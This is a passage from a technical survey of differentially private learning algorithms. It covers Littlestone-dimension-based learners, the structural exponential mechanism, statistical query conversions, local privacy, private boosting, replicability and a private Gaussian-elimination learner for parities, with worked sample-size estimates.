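Comparing dimensions works even where counting functions does not, as with point functions on an infinite domain, for which L = 1. Exactly one point function labels a given x with 1, so the set of functions that do so has dimension 0, while the infinitely many others still have dimension 1. The SOA therefore predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a positive example. This constant predictor is not a point function, so the SOA is an improper learner.

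Each prediction by an SOA predictor requires computing two Littlestone dimensions. If a private learner publishes such a predictor, then unless the class has some helpful structure, the learner must compute Littlestone dimensions to find the predictor, and anyone who applies it to a new patient must compute them too.

### A predictor that recurs across samples

Bun and colleagues reduce private learning to a property they call global stability. A learner is globally stable for a distribution D, with parameter η, if it outputs one particular function h with probability at least η over fresh samples from D. Ordinary learners often lack this property. For example, a threshold learner that places its cut-off at the largest positive example can give a different cut-off on nearly every sample.

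A globally stable learner is easy to make private. The private version runs it on about log(1/(ηβδ))/(ηε) separate samples and collects the outputs. Each training example affects only one run, and so only one output. The stable histogram, a standard private procedure, then publishes the functions that occur often, of which there are at most about 2/η. Finally, the exponential mechanism uses fresh examples to pick an accurate one.

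If each run draws n₀ fresh examples and outputs a function that fits all of them, then functions that are output often are also accurate. A given function with error above α fits all n₀ examples with probability at most e^(−αn₀), and a run can output it only if it fits, so its probability η of being output is also at most e^(−αn₀). A function that is output with probability η therefore has error at most ln(1/η)/n₀.

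The harder task is to make some function recur. If the SOA often makes all L possible mistakes on a random sample, it often ends with the target itself, and the target is the recurring function. If it usually makes fewer, its final predictor may vary from sample to sample. Bun and colleagues force further mistakes by a kind of tournament:

1. Draw two independent samples and run the SOA on both.
2. If the two predictors are equal, start again with new samples.
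3. Otherwise find a point x on which they disagree and toss a coin for its label.
4. Add x with this label to the sample whose predictor gets it wrong, and let that sample advance to the next round.

Every round adds one mistake to the winner's history. If every coin toss gives the true label, then after L rounds the SOA has made L mistakes on examples consistent with the target, so it has found the target. The learner can stop at an earlier round if some predictor recurs often there. Because that round isn't known in advance, the learner picks the number of rounds at random between 0 and L.

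The general learners are slow because the guessed labels are unlikely to all be correct. The analysis requires every label in both contestants to be correct, since either may win, and the newly guessed label must be correct too. If the probability of success after one round is ρ, it is therefore about ρ²/2 after the next. The probability starts at 1/2, falls to 1/8 and then 1/128, and is 1 in 2^(2^L − 1) after L rounds, which is about one in 2 billion for L = 5. Since the learner needs roughly 1/η runs, the sample size is doubly exponential in L, and so is the time needed just to read the data.

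Bun and colleagues warn against treating their equivalence as an efficient conversion between online and private learners. Even with a short sample, step 3 would require searching the domain for a point where the two predictors disagree. Both predictors are SOA rules, which need Littlestone dimensions at every point they examine.

### Subclasses whose predictor stays put

Ghazi and colleagues avoid the guessing by looking for a subclass whose SOA predictor is the same on nearly every sample, without reducing the dimension to 0.

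A class G is irreducible if, for every point x and at least one of the two labels, the functions in G that assign that label to x have the same Littlestone dimension as G. Point functions on an infinite domain are irreducible, because the functions that assign 0 to any given point still have dimension 1. A class of exactly two functions is not irreducible, because at a point where they differ, each label leaves only one function, which reduces the dimension from 1 to 0.

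If G is irreducible and a class G′ contains G and has the same dimension, then G and G′ have the same SOA predictor. At any x, the label that preserves the dimension of G also preserves that of G′, because the functions in G′ that give x this label include those in G that do. Only one label can preserve the dimension of G′, so both SOA predictors choose it.

To use this, let H(S, a) be the set of functions in H whose training error on S is at most a, and let H(D, a) be the same set defined by true error. With enough examples, training and true errors differ by at most γ/2 for all functions in H, and then

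H(S, a − γ) ⊆ H(D, a − γ/2) ⊆ H(S, a).

If the smallest of these sets is irreducible and has the same dimension as the largest, all three have the same SOA predictor. The middle set depends only on the distribution, so almost every sample leads to the same function, and the choice of function no longer depends on any one record.

The condition can fail in two ways. If the dimension of H(S, a − γ) is lower than that of H(S, a), the algorithm reduces a by γ and tries again. This can happen at most L times, so γ can be about α/L, and a step of that size requires samples of about L³/α² examples. If the dimension stays the same but the set is reducible, some point x lowers the dimension whichever label it receives, and the algorithm follows both labels separately. This x may differ from sample to sample, so Ghazi and colleagues require a stronger form of irreducibility, in which every tree of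 questions up to a given depth has a path that preserves the dimension. The required depth doubles at each stage.

The branching produces a tree with up to 2^Õ(L²) leaves, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and each leaf can give a predictor. With high probability, the list from one sample contains at least one of L + 1 special predictors that depend only on the distribution. The learner builds such lists from about L³ separate samples and privately selects a function that appears on many of them. The number of samples needed for private selection grows only with the logarithm of a list's length, so a list of 2^(L²) functions adds a factor of about L². Each sample contains L³ examples, so the learner needs about L⁶ examples in total.

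The running time depends on the lists. At L = 20, the bound on the number of leaves exceeds 2^210, or about 10^63. At each leaf, the algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension of a set of low-error functions and tests whether the set is irreducible. A direct test tries every point of the domain at every level of the tree of questions. Ghazi and colleagues also make the learner proper by turning its output into a member of H, but that step requires solving a game in which one player chooses among all functions in H and the other among all points.

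Lyu keeps this plan but needs fewer examples. The algorithm divides the data into groups and compares low-error sets between groups, without reference to the unknown distribution. At each stage, the permitted error is multiplied by 1 − 1/(3L) instead of being reduced by a fixed amount. Estimating a small error rate to within a given percentage takes fewer examples than a fixed margin would need, which saves a factor of about L/α. The bound becomes L⁵/(αε), with the best possible dependence on α.

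Lyu's account also explains more clearly why disagreement is useful. Suppose two classes and their intersection all have dimension L, and the two classes' SOA predictors disagree at x. For either label of x, one of the two classes drops below dimension L, so the intersection does too. A disagreement therefore always identifies a point whose label simplifies the problem. But the algorithm still has to construct up to 2^O(L²) candidates from the data before selecting from them.

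### Letting the candidates depend on the data

The ordinary exponential mechanism needs a list of candidates fixed in advance. If the learner builds the list C(S) from its dataset S, a candidate may be on the list for S but not on the list for a neighbouring dataset S′. An observer who sees that candidate then knows the data were not S′. Pure privacy forbids this, but approximate privacy allows it if such candidates have total probability at most δ.

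Moran and Yan achieve this by giving every candidate h a rank ρ(h), a whole number that does not depend on the data, and by adding a bonus for high rank to the score. Their structural exponential mechanism outputs h from C(S) with probability

Pr[h] = exp(ε·[q(S, h) + λ·ρ(h)]/2Δ) / Σ_g exp(ε·[q(S, g) + λ·ρ(g)]/2Δ),

where the sum runs over all g in C(S) and

λ = Δ + (2Δ/ε)·ln(8B/δ).

As before, q is the score and Δ its sensitivity. The number B ≥ 1 limits how many candidates can vanish in the same place, in a sense that the conditions make precise. For any neighbours S and S′, in either order, there must be a map F from C(S) to C(S′) such that:

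1. The score of any fixed candidate changes by at most Δ between S and S′.
2. F leaves a candidate unchanged if it is on both lists, and sends a vanishing candidate to one of strictly higher rank.
3. For each h in C(S′) and each t ≥ 1, F sends at most B^t candidates of rank ρ(h) − t to h.
4. The score of g on S differs from the score of F(g) on S′ by at most Δ.

The map appears only in the proof, so the algorithm never has to compute it. If every candidate has rank 0 and the list is fixed, F can leave everything unchanged, and the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential mechanism.

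To see why vanishing candidates cost only δ, set Δ = 1 and call the numerator in the formula the weight of a candidate. Let g be on the list for S but not for S′, and let h = F(g) have rank higher by t. The scores of g and h differ by at most 1, while h receives an additional bonus of λt. Hence

weight of g on S ≤ e^(ε(1 − λt)/2) · (weight of h on S′) ≤ (δ/8B)^t · (weight of h on S′).

At most B^t vanishing candidates with this rank gap share the image h, so their total weight is at most (δ/8)^t times the weight of h. Summing this bound over t = 1, 2, 3, … and then over all h shows that the vanishing candidates have at most δ/4 of the total weight on S′. For ε ≤ 1, the total weights on S and S′ differ by a factor of less than 2, so the probability of drawing a vanishing candidate is at most δ/2.

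A candidate on both lists keeps its rank, so its weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum in the denominator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) + δ/4, where the δ/4 again comes from vanishing candidates. The product of the two factors is at most e^ε + δ/2. So for every set T of outputs, the probability of an output in T under S is at most e^ε times its probability under S′, plus δ.

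The bonus may lead the mechanism to prefer a high-ranking candidate with a worse score. With probability at least 1 − β, the output's score falls short of the best on the list by at most

(2Δ/ε)·[R·ln(16B/δ) + ln(|C(S)|/β)],

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest ranks on the list. The length of the list again enters only through its logarithm, so a list can be far too long to write down without requiring many examples.

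### Subspaces of dimension 20

Linear subspaces are the simplest example of the mechanism. Let the examples be vectors with k coordinates over any field, where each function in H labels the vectors in some subspace of dimension at most L with 1 and all others with 0. An online learner can predict 1 on the span of the positive examples so far and 0 elsewhere. Each mistake adds a dimension to the span, so the learner makes at most L mistakes. This bound is tight, and v also equals L.

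The private learner ignores the negative examples and lists every subspace of dimension at most L spanned by positive examples. The score of a subspace is the number of positive examples it contains. Its rank is its codimension (k minus its dimension), so smaller subspaces receive a larger bonus.

Deleting one positive example u removes a subspace V from the list only if no set of the remaining examples spans V. The remaining examples inside V then span a subspace W with one dimension fewer, and F maps V to W. The rank goes up by 1, and the two scores differ by at most 1. Only one removed subspace can map to a given W, namely the span of W and u, so B = 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, λ is about 33. A subspace with one more dimension must contain about 33 more positive examples to offset the bonus, which is enough to hide the effect of any single example.

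When the data are realizable, every candidate lies inside the target subspace, so the output can produce false negatives but not false positives. Moran and Yan obtain a sample size of order L·log(1/δ) for fixed α, β and ε. Dharangutte and Sanyal prove a matching lower bound for δ that is not too small, so the extra samples that the rank bonus requires are unavoidable for this class.

The list may contain up to (en/L)^L subspaces, which is about 5 × 10^42 for L = 20 and n = 1,000. If the thousand examples are real vectors in general position inside a 20-dimensional target, every set of at most 19 of them spans a different subspace. The list then has at least about 7 × 10^39 candidates, which is within a factor of 1,000 of the bound. Computing their weights at a billion per second would take about 10^23 years.

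A thousand examples are too few for a useful guarantee. At ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and β = 0.05, the explicit bound allows the output to misclassify 866 of them. More examples improve the accuracy but lengthen the list of candidates. With about 9,600 examples, the bound on the training error falls to 10 per cent, but the bound on the number of candidates rises to 2 × 10^62.

There may be a faster way to draw from the same distribution. Another algorithm already learns subspaces in polynomial time, using a number of examples that grows like L². Moran and Yan leave open whether an efficient learner can match their linear bound.

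### A rank for every class

Other classes have no codimension, so Moran and Yan define a substitute called rank. For a function h and a set of points A, let H[h, A] be the set of functions in H that agree with h on A. The function h has rank at least r if, for every j from 0 to r, H[h, A] has Littlestone dimension at least j whenever A has at most L + 1 − j points. If h has high rank, the functions in H that agree with it on any few points still form a class of high Littlestone dimension.

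The condition for j = 0 requires only that the labels of h on any L + 1 points agree with some member of H. The learner draws its candidates from the functions that satisfy this condition, which need not belong to H. For point functions on an infinite domain, the constant function 0 has rank 1, because fixing one of its labels still leaves infinitely many point functions. Each point function has rank 0, because its single positive label identifies it. For subspaces, the rank is L minus the dimension, so it differs from the codimension by a constant.

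A function h of rank r has a witness, a set of at most L − r points whose labels distinguish h from every other function of rank r or higher. If H is restricted to the functions that agree with h on the witness, the SOA predictor of the restricted class is h. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a witness for every function in the universe.

To build the list for a sample, the algorithm divides the universe into version spaces, one for each way of labelling the sample points. Within each version space, it goes through the ranks from L down to 0 and selects each function unless that function agrees with an already selected, higher-ranking function h on h's witness. If a selected function g drops off the list when the data change, then the new list contains a higher-ranking function h that agrees with g on h's witness and on all the new sample points, and F sends g to h.

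The selection leaves few functions of equal rank in any one version space. If it left too many, some of them would form a family in which nearly all members agree at any given point. The majority vote of such a family has a higher rank than its members, so the procedure would have dealt with it earlier and then excluded some of the members.

This argument leaves at most 2·[2(L + 1)]^L candidates per version space and at most (en/L)^L version spaces. For L = 20 and n = 1,000, the product of these two bounds is about 3 × 10^75. The same argument within a single witness gives B = 4(L + 1). In the analysis of the mechanism, the range of ranks then adds a term L·ln B, which produces the factor of log L in the sample bound. This factor is absent for subspaces because they have B = 1.

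Constructing the list takes even more work than its length suggests. Checking directly whether one function belongs to the universe requires examining every set of L + 1 points, and there are nearly 10^385 such sets when L = 20 and b = 64. The learner must also find ranks and witnesses for every function in the universe, including those it never selects, which requires the Littlestone dimensions of the corresponding parts of H. Moran and Yan's theorem concerns only sample size, and they do not present the construction as a practical procedure.

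### How hard is it to compute the Littlestone dimension?

A fast way to compute Littlestone dimensions would remove one obstacle for all of these learners. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, summarise what is known when the input is a table of the label that each function in H gives to each point. Frances and Litman showed that the problem is at least as hard as computing the VC dimension, which makes it LOGNP-hard. LOGNP is a class of problems with solutions short enough to try them all in quasi-polynomial time, but with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

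Manurangsi and Rubinstein gave an exact algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, about s^(log s) on an input of size s. The recursive definition lets one test whether the dimension is at least d by trying every point x and testing whether both parts have dimension at least d − 1. This recursion has at most log₂|H| levels, because L ≤ log₂|H|, and this keeps the running time quasi-polynomial. Manurangsi and Rubinstein also showed that even approximating the dimension is hard under the randomised exponential time hypothesis (that no randomised algorithm can solve 3SAT in subexponential time). Approximate values would be of limited use to the SOA, because it compares two dimensions that may differ by only 1.

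For private learning, the size of the table is a problem even without the hardness results for computing the dimension. A table for thresholds on 2^64 points would have about 2^128 entries, and the recursion just described would need on the order of 2^4,160 steps. Even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the table's size would take time exponential in b, because the number of functions and the number of points usually both grow exponentially with b.

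The computation can be easy for structured classes. For thresholds, the SOA amounts to binary search. For intervals on a line of N points, Daga and Ramu derive an exact formula for the dimension and an optimal online learner that takes O(log N) time per prediction. The obvious learner waits for a positive example and then runs a binary search for each endpoint, but for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force it to make one more mistake than necessary. The private learners would need more than such a formula, because they have to compute the dimensions of irregular subclasses, such as all intervals with a training error of at most 7 per cent on a given dataset.

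These obstacles apply to algorithms that compute dimensions or work through the candidates one by one. They do not show that every private learner is slow, because nothing here shows that a fast private learner would give a fast way to compute L. For example, Bun and colleagues leave open whether a learner could always access H through an optimisation solver instead.

The hardness of computing L does not necessarily mean that private learning is slow. The VC dimension is also LOGNP-hard to compute from a table, yet the fast non-private learner for conjunctions never computes it. Similarly, the polynomial-time private learner for conjunctions over k variables does not need the value of L. All the constructions above would take time exponential in k or worse for this class if carried out directly.

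## Which non-private learners can be made private in polynomial time?

The general learners are slow because they search all of H or an even larger set. Another approach is to start with a fast non-private algorithm and change only how it uses the data. This works for any algorithm that needs only averages over its examples, because replacing one record shifts an average of yes-or-no answers over n examples by at most 1/n.

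### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, defined the statistical query model for a different purpose, learning from examples with some wrong labels. The learner never sees an example. It submits a query, which consists of a yes-or-no property χ of a labelled example and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of

P_χ = Pr[χ(x, c(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

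The answer may be any number in that range, including the least helpful one. An efficient statistical query learner makes polynomially many queries, each about a property that can be checked in polynomial time, and its 1/τ is at most polynomial.

The fast conjunction learner described earlier does not fit this model, because it strikes out a condition as soon as a single positive example violates it. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* gives a version that uses averages. Call a condition such as "x₇ is false" a literal, so that k variables give 2k literals. For each literal z, let p(z) be the probability that a random example has label 1 and violates z. The learner asks for every p(z) with tolerance τ = α/(4k) and outputs the AND of all literals whose answer is at most τ. (The chapter's own learner asks a second query per literal, which the argument below does not need.)

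If a literal z belongs to the target, then p(z) = 0, so the learner keeps it. The hypothesis therefore contains every literal of the target and can err only by rejecting positive examples. It rejects a positive example only if the example violates a literal the learner kept. Each kept literal has p(z) ≤ 2τ, and there are at most 2k of them, so the error is at most 4kτ = α.

### Answering queries with noise

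Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, showed that a database that returns slightly noisy counts can answer the queries of any such learner. Their paper appeared a year before differential privacy was defined and used a related definition, which limits how much the answers can change an observer's odds about any property of one person's record. The same construction also satisfies differential privacy.

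Suppose the learner asks m queries. For each one, the algorithm counts the examples with property χ and adds Laplace noise of scale m/ε, whose density at distance u from zero is proportional to e^(−εu/m). Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the density of any answer by a factor of at most e^(ε/m). By basic composition, the m answers together are private with parameter ε. After division by n, the noise in one answer exceeds τ/2 in absolute value with probability e^(−ετn/(2m)).

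The other half of the tolerance has to cover sampling error, the difference between a frequency in the data and the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error, and adding up the failure probabilities over all m queries gives

n ≥ max{ 2·ln(4m/β)/τ², 2m·ln(2m/β)/(ετ) }.

The first term would be there without privacy, and the second accounts for the noise added for privacy. Both are polynomial if m and 1/τ are, so every efficient statistical query learner can be made into an efficient private learner, even under pure privacy. The second term is smaller than the first when mτ is below about ε. Blum and colleagues likewise note that counts vary by about √n from sample to sample even without privacy, and that the added noise can be much smaller if the number of queries is small compared with n.

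This calculation assumes that the learner fixes its queries in advance. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the simplest remedy is to use fresh examples for each query. Each record then affects only one count, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough. The total number of examples needed to offset the noise stays the same, but the sampling term grows by a factor of m.

### Two hundred noisy counts

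For conjunctions over 100 variables with α = 0.1, the learner asks 200 queries with tolerance 0.00025. At ε = 1 the noise on each count has scale 200. Even if the noise may use up the whole tolerance, keeping all 200 answers accurate with probability 95 per cent takes

n ≥ 200·ln(200/0.05)/0.00025 ≈ 6.6 million

examples. The general sampling bound is more demanding still. It asks for about 72 million examples to estimate 200 arbitrary probabilities this precisely, with or without privacy. The conjunction learner can avoid that cost because it only has to distinguish a probability of exactly 0 from one above 0.0005. Before noise, the count for a literal in the target is 0, while the count for a harmful literal is in the thousands. A Chernoff bound shows that about 7.2 million examples cover sampling and noise together.

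The exponential mechanism needs about 9,100 examples for the same accuracy and privacy, so the fast learner uses roughly 700 times as much data. But the fast learner makes only about 1.4 billion simple checks, which take a second or two. At the same speed, the exponential mechanism would need 10^31 years.

Putting m = 2k and τ = α/(4k) into the noise requirement shows where the extra examples go:

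n ≥ 8k²·ln(2k/β)/(εα).

The sample size of the query-based learner grows quadratically in k, whereas the exponential mechanism's grows only linearly. One factor of k comes from dividing ε among the queries, and the other comes from the small tolerance needed to keep many small errors from adding up.

Better composition reduces the first of these. Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020), in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*, use an accounting method called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which describes the privacy loss by a single number ρ that adds up over queries. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on m counts gives ρ = m/(2σ²), and this implies approximate privacy with

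ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

for any δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, ρ may be about 0.0175, so σ is about 76. The noise then requires about 1.1 million examples, a sixth of the earlier number, and the requirement grows like k^1.5 instead of k², up to logarithmic factors. But the guarantee is now only approximate privacy, and the sample is still some 120 times what the exponential mechanism needs.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) calls the conversion efficient but impractical for most tasks of interest, because the privacy guarantees are relatively weak. That seems fair for a single hospital, but may be less so for a national health register, which could supply a million records.

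### Which classes the conversion covers

Kearns found that practically every class known to be efficiently learnable could also be learned from statistical queries. These include conjunctions, decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules) and axis-aligned rectangles in any number of dimensions. For some classes the learner works only under particular distributions, such as halfspaces through the origin when the examples are spread evenly in all directions. Kearns also covers constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution, but that learner takes slightly more than polynomial time.

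Blum and colleagues recast several practical methods, including k-means clustering, principal component analysis and the ID3 decision-tree algorithm, as sequences of noisy sums. Their change to the perceptron, a classic learner for halfspaces, is typical. Instead of correcting the hypothesis with one misclassified example at a time, the private version uses a noisy average of all currently misclassified examples. It stops when too few remain for the average to be distinguished from the noise.

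Kearns's learner for rectangles needs a change to be private, because it draws unlabelled points from D to cut each axis into intervals, and in private learning those points are confidential. On a grid with N points per axis, the learner can instead find each cut by binary search, using about log₂N statistical queries per cut. This method cannot work on an infinite line, because no private learner exists for thresholds there.

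The conversion also covers ORs of three ANDs, the kind of class used earlier as an example of hard proper learning. Such a formula can be rewritten as an AND of ORs of at most three literals each, so the learner can treat every possible short OR as a new literal and run the conjunction algorithm. Over 100 variables there are about 1.3 million of these ORs, and with the same α, β and ε as before, the learner needs about 6 × 10^14 examples to tolerate the noise. Gaussian noise lowers this to about 9 × 10^11, which is still more than a hundred times the number of people alive, so nobody could collect the data even though the learner's running time is polynomial in k. The exponential mechanism would need about 27,000 examples.

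### Why averages say nothing about parities

Parities are the main class that the conversion leaves out. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query learner exists for them, although an algorithm can learn them quickly from noiseless examples by solving a system of linear equations.

To see why, write labels as +1 and −1, and let D be uniform on strings of k bits. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is 0. The correct answer to any query χ can be written as

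P_χ = C + (correlation of g with the target), where g(x) = [χ(x, +1) − χ(x, −1)]/2,

and C does not depend on the target. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g², which is at most 1/4. So at most 1/(4τ²) parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ. For all the others, C itself is a permitted answer, and it reveals nothing about the target except that it is not one of those few.

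With k = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most 250,000 of about 10^30 parities, so the learner needs on the order of 10^24 queries. It cannot stop early with a hypothesis that fits several of the remaining parities, because no function can have error below 1/4 for two different parities. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues cite the general bound, which rules out learners that ask at most 2^(k/3) queries of tolerance at least 2^(−k/3), even with unlimited computing time.

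The statistical query dimension generalises this argument. For a class H and a distribution D, it is the largest d such that H contains d functions whose pairwise correlations under D are all at most 1/d in absolute value. For parities under the uniform distribution, d = 2^k. If d grows faster than any polynomial, no learner with polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance can do noticeably better than guessing. If d is polynomial, polynomially many queries suffice to beat guessing, because the learner can compare the target with a short list of functions, one of which must be correlated with it.

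A class can have a fast private learner even if its statistical query dimension is too large for efficient learning from averages. Parities, for example, have an efficient private learner that works with the equations directly. A large dimension also does not rule out efficient learning from noisy labels, the problem for which Kearns designed the statistical query model. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a polynomial-time noise-tolerant learner for parities that depend only on the first O(log k · log log k) bits. There are more than polynomially many such parities, so statistical queries cannot learn them efficiently.

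### When each person adds the noise

So far a trusted party has held the raw data. In local privacy, each person randomises their own record before sharing it, and this step must be differentially private on a dataset containing only that record. The oldest example is Warner's survey technique, in which people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. Either answer is at most twice as likely from one person as from another, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

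Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that local learners and statistical query learners can learn exactly the same classes, up to polynomial factors in the resources. One direction resembles the earlier conversion. Each person reports whether their example has property χ, plus Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and the learner averages the reports. The n separate noises partly cancel, but their average still has size about 1/(ε√n), compared with 1/(εn) when a trusted party adds noise once. With separate people for each query, the learner needs on the order of

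m·log(m/β)/(ε²τ²)

people. For the 200 conjunction queries at ε = 1, this is about 27 billion even before constant factors, more than three times the world's population.

Statistical queries can also simulate a local protocol, which is more surprising because the protocol may use any randomising step R, however complicated. To simulate one person's report, the learner first runs R on a dummy record to get a candidate report w. Since R is private, the probability that the dummy record produces w is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that a real person's record does. The learner uses a statistical query to estimate how likely a random person is to report w. It then accepts w with a probability that corrects for the difference, or tries again. On average it needs on the order of e^ε attempts per report. The simulation runs in polynomial time if the probabilities of R's outputs are easy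 to compute, which is true of the local protocols then in the literature.

Local learners therefore need exponentially many people to learn parities, whereas a trusted party can learn them privately from a modest sample.

It also matters whether a learner can base later questions on earlier answers. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a class called masked parity, in which each function is defined by a secret string r of k bits and one more secret bit a. In half of the examples, the label reveals one bit of r. In the other half, the label is the parity of the input bits that r selects, flipped if a = 1. Under the uniform distribution, a learner can find r with k questions and then find a with one more, which depends on r. A learner that must prepare all its questions in advance cannot ask that last one, and it needs exponentially many people to get its error reliably below 1/4. This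 is a problem for surveys, where going back to people with new questions is expensive.

### Combining weak private learners

Boosting builds an accurate learner from one that is only slightly better than guessing. A weak learner with advantage γ has error at most 1/2 − γ on any weighting of the training examples. Boosting runs the weak learner many times, each time increasing the weight of examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and outputs a majority vote of the hypotheses.

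The standard methods can concentrate most of the weight on one unusual record, which then largely determines the next hypothesis. Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell prevent this by capping the weights. No example may receive more than 1/(κn) of the total weight, where κ is the fraction of the training examples that the final vote may get wrong. They show that boosting is private under two conditions:

1. If one record changes and the weights shift slightly, the distribution of the weak learner's output changes only slightly.
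2. If the earlier hypotheses stay the same, replacing one record shifts the weights only slightly.

Their reweighting rule meets the second condition, with a shift of order 1/(κn). It computes the weights from scratch in each round, using the data and the earlier hypotheses. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's 2010 private boosting algorithm also carried information about past weights from round to round, and much of its analysis went into protecting that information.

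The number of rounds is 16·ln(1/κ)/γ². A weak learner with 40 per cent error has γ = 0.1, and a vote with 5 per cent training error has κ = 0.05, so getting from one to the other takes about 4,800 rounds. The values of ρ add up over the rounds, so the overall ε is roughly √4,800, or about 70, times that of a single round. The weak learner must therefore be much more private than the vote needs to be.

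Privacy also helps to show that the vote works on new examples. Bassily and colleagues proved that if an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private and the sample is large enough, the training and true errors of its hypothesis differ by at most 18ε, except with probability δ/ε. The argument applies to any class with a private weak learner, but the constant 18 forces ε to be small. For α = 0.1, Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell need ε below about 0.003.

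Boosting cannot make a non-private weak learner private, but it makes private learners easier to design, because the designer can start from a private weak learner. The main application, learning halfspaces with a large margin, starts from a noisy weighted average of the examples.

### Learners that give the same answer twice

The globally stable learners of Bun, Livni and Moran need some function to recur across samples, which may happen only rarely. Replicable learning makes recurrence much easier by letting the different runs share their random choices. A learner A is ϱ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

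Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ϱ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from D and r is the same string of coin tosses in both runs.

For example, two samples will almost never give exactly the same estimate of an average. But both runs can round their estimates to a grid whose position they choose at random with the shared coins. If the estimates are much closer together than the grid points, the runs will usually round to the same value. Kalavasis and colleagues recall a result of Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell that any efficient statistical query learner has an efficient replicable version.

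*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) makes any replicable learner private in much the same way as a globally stable one. The conversion draws the learner's random coins r once, independently of the data, runs the learner with these coins on about log(1/δ)/ε separate samples, and privately selects the function that most runs returned. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, log(1/δ)/ε is about 14, so the sample size and running time grow by a modest factor. The resulting learner satisfies approximate privacy. Under cryptographic assumptions, private learners cannot in general be efficiently converted into replicable ones.

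This route covers some learners that statistical queries cannot express. With enough uniformly random examples, the linear equations for a parity almost always have one solution, so Gaussian elimination returns the same parity on nearly every sample. Under other distributions the equations may have many solutions, and the one returned can vary with the sample. Kalavasis and colleagues extend replicable learning of parities to distributions where a decision tree of small depth ℓ can compute the probability of each string and changing a 0 to a 1 never makes a string less likely. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial when ℓ is constant but grows exponentially with ℓ, whereas the private parity learner of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues runs in polynomial time under every distribution.

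## How are parities and linear equations learned privately, and what limits remain?

Noisy averages reveal almost nothing about a parity, yet parities have a polynomial-time private learner. A secret string r of k bits defines a parity over k bits, which labels an example x with

c_r(x) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_kx_k (mod 2).

There are 2^k parities, one for each r. Every labelled example is a linear equation in the unknown bits of r, so a non-private learner can use Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate unknowns. The learner outputs any string that solves all the equations, and about (k·ln 2 + ln(1/β))/α examples are enough.

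Adding an equation leaves the set of solutions unchanged if the equation follows from the earlier ones, halves the set if it is independent of them, and empties the set if it contradicts them. A contradiction cannot occur when some parity labels all the data correctly, but a proof of privacy has to cover that case too.

### A learner that sometimes refuses

The learner of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues works as follows:

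1. With probability 1/2, refuse, which means returning a failure symbol instead of a parity.
2. Otherwise select each example independently with probability p = ε/4.
3. Solve the equations of the selected examples by Gaussian elimination.
4. Output a uniformly random solution, or refuse if there is none.

To see why this is private, take two datasets that differ only in example i, and consider any parity h. Let Q be the probability of outputting h when the selection leaves out example i. This probability is the same for both datasets. If the selection includes example i, the extra equation either rules out h or leaves at least half of the solutions, so the probability of h is at most 2Q. The overall probability of h is therefore at most 2pQ + (1 − p)Q = (1 + p)Q on one dataset and at least (1 − p)Q on the other. The ratio is at most

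(1 + p)/(1 − p) = 1 + 2p/(1 − p) ≤ 1 + ε ≤ e^ε

for every ε up to 2.

Subsampling ensures that the learner outputs h with probability at least (1 − p)Q even when example i contradicts h. Step 1 makes the learner refuse at least half the time. A contradictory example can raise the probability of refusing by at most p, which is a small proportional increase, so the same bound of 1 + 2p/(1 − p) holds for refusals. Without step 1, the learner would never refuse on consistent data but would sometimes refuse on a neighbouring dataset, so a refusal would reveal that the data were contradictory.

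A system with three unknown bits shows the effect. Suppose the selection includes the example 110 with label 1 and the example 011 with label 1. They give the equations r₁ + r₂ = 1 and r₂ + r₃ = 1, whose solutions are 010 and 101. Let ε = 0.4, so that p = 0.1. The output then depends on the third person's record in this way:

| Third record | Its equation | Output 010 | Output 101 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
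| 101, label 0 | r₁ + r₃ = 0, already implied | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 001, label 1 | r₃ = 1, independent | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| 101, label 1 | r₁ + r₃ = 1, contradictory | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The largest ratio within a column is 0.275/0.225 (about 1.22), which is below the definition's limit of e^0.4 (about 1.49). Averaging over which of the other examples the learner selects cannot increase the ratio.

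### Confidence by repetition

Given n ≥ 8·(k·ln 2 + ln 4)/(εα) examples, this learner has at least a 1/4 chance of outputting a parity with error at most α. It fails in step 1 with probability 1/2. It can also fail because it selects too few examples or because the sample is unrepresentative, and each of these has probability at most 1/8.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues raise the success probability by running the learner on about log(1/β)/log(4/3) separate batches of data. They then count each output's mistakes on a further test batch, add Laplace noise to the counts, and return the parity with the lowest noisy count. Each person's record lies in only one batch, so the runs do not use up the privacy budget jointly. The total number of examples is of order

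k·log(1/β)/(εα).

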